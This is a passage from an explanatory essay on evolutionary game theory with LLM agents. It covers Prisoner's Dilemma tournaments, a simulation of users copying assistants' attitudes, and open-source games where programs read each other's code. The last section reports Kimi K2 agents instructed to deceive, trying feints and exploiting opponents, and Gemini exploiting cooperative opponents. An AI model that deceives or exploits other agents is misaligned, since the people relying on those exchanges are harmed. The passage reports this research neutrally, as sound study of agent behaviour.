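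Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other, and successful types then gained members at the expense of the others. This is selection, though of a rough kind. To speed it up, Payne and Alloui-Cros squared the ratio of fitness to average fitness used in the step-by-step replicator dynamics, then rounded to whole players. A type with two members would stay at two if it scored 11% above the average but get a third if it scored 12% above, before a final adjustment to bring the total back to 24.

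The language models almost never died out. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. In one tournament Gemini eliminated OpenAI's model and all but one of the other types. Anthropic's Claude, which took part only in the last tournament, was the most forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their four main tournaments only once, so the rankings may partly reflect luck. The nearly 32,000 moves and explanations are better evidence that the models, at least in these now-old versions, had different styles.

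Selection changed how many copies of each model took part, but not the models themselves. Within a match, the models adapted only by reasoning, often trying to work out what kind of opponent they were facing and how long the match would last. Stahl's mixture of fixed and "smart" players also included deliberating players as one type among several.

### When users imitate one another

Selection can also act through users. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose an AI assistant and give it a general attitude, either "collective" or "selfish". The language models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the assistants' strategies in advance, first in words and then as code. Each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each of three games, 9,216 in total.

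The games last 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public-good game, a player can keep 1 unit or contribute it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the whole group.
- In the shared-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and anyone who doesn't contribute also keeps 1.
- In the shared-resource game, players take a small or a large amount from a common stock. If everyone takes the small amount, they use up half the stock and it grows back. If everyone takes the large amount, it is gone for good.

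After four games, each user looks at one other user and may copy that person's choice of model and attitude. The probability of copying is 50% if both earned the same and rises with the other's advantage, to at most 73%. Occasionally a user switches model or attitude at random. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run. The table gives averages for the last 100 generations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total the group could earn and 100% at the highest.

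| Game | "Collective" users, groups of 4 | "Collective" users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish assistants took over and almost everyone did badly. This is partly because contributors get back less in larger groups, as in the model by Hauert and colleagues. Here, they get back half of what they put in when the group has four members, but only about 3% when it has 64. Chance also helps cooperation in small groups. If half the users choose "collective", about 6% of groups of four will contain only users who chose it, and they do well enough for others to copy them. Such a group almost never forms with 64 members.

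Willis and colleagues found that the strength of selection affected the numbers, but larger groups still carried a greater risk of poor results in the other settings they tried. They also acknowledge that real users have habits, loyalties and switching costs. The simulation is therefore better evidence of the direction of the pressure than of how far or how fast it would push real people.

Selection in the experiment acts on users' choices of model and attitude. A user who copies a neighbour's choice gets a strategy drawn at random from those written for that combination, so the strategies themselves don't evolve. By Boudry and Friederich's standard, all of these assistants are domesticated, because the users control the copying. Even the selfish assistants are doing what their users asked, and the harm comes from the users' conflicting interests. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between users,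 so better control over each assistant wouldn't solve it.

### Agents that read each other's code

One possible remedy is to let the assistants inspect the other player's strategy. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the opponent's program before it moves.

This can make cooperation stable even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. One example is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each, while any other program earns at most 1 against it, so the program is an ESS. It can also invade a population of defectors, because it earns 1 against them, the same as they earn against each other, and 3 against a copy of itself. However, renaming one variable in one of two copies would make them defect against each other.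 More useful programs have to work out what different code will do, and can then be misled.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner paired agents based on the language model Kimi K2 and had each agent write such a program. After each contest, both agents saw the other's code and wrote a new program, ten times in all. Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried feints and exploited opponents more often, but they didn't do much better than the agents they played against.

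These paired contests involve no selection. An agent that studies its opponent's last program and writes a better reply is much closer to the deliberating player of classical theory than to a stag. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also analysed a population in which the three kinds of agent compete, and there selection determines how common each objective becomes.
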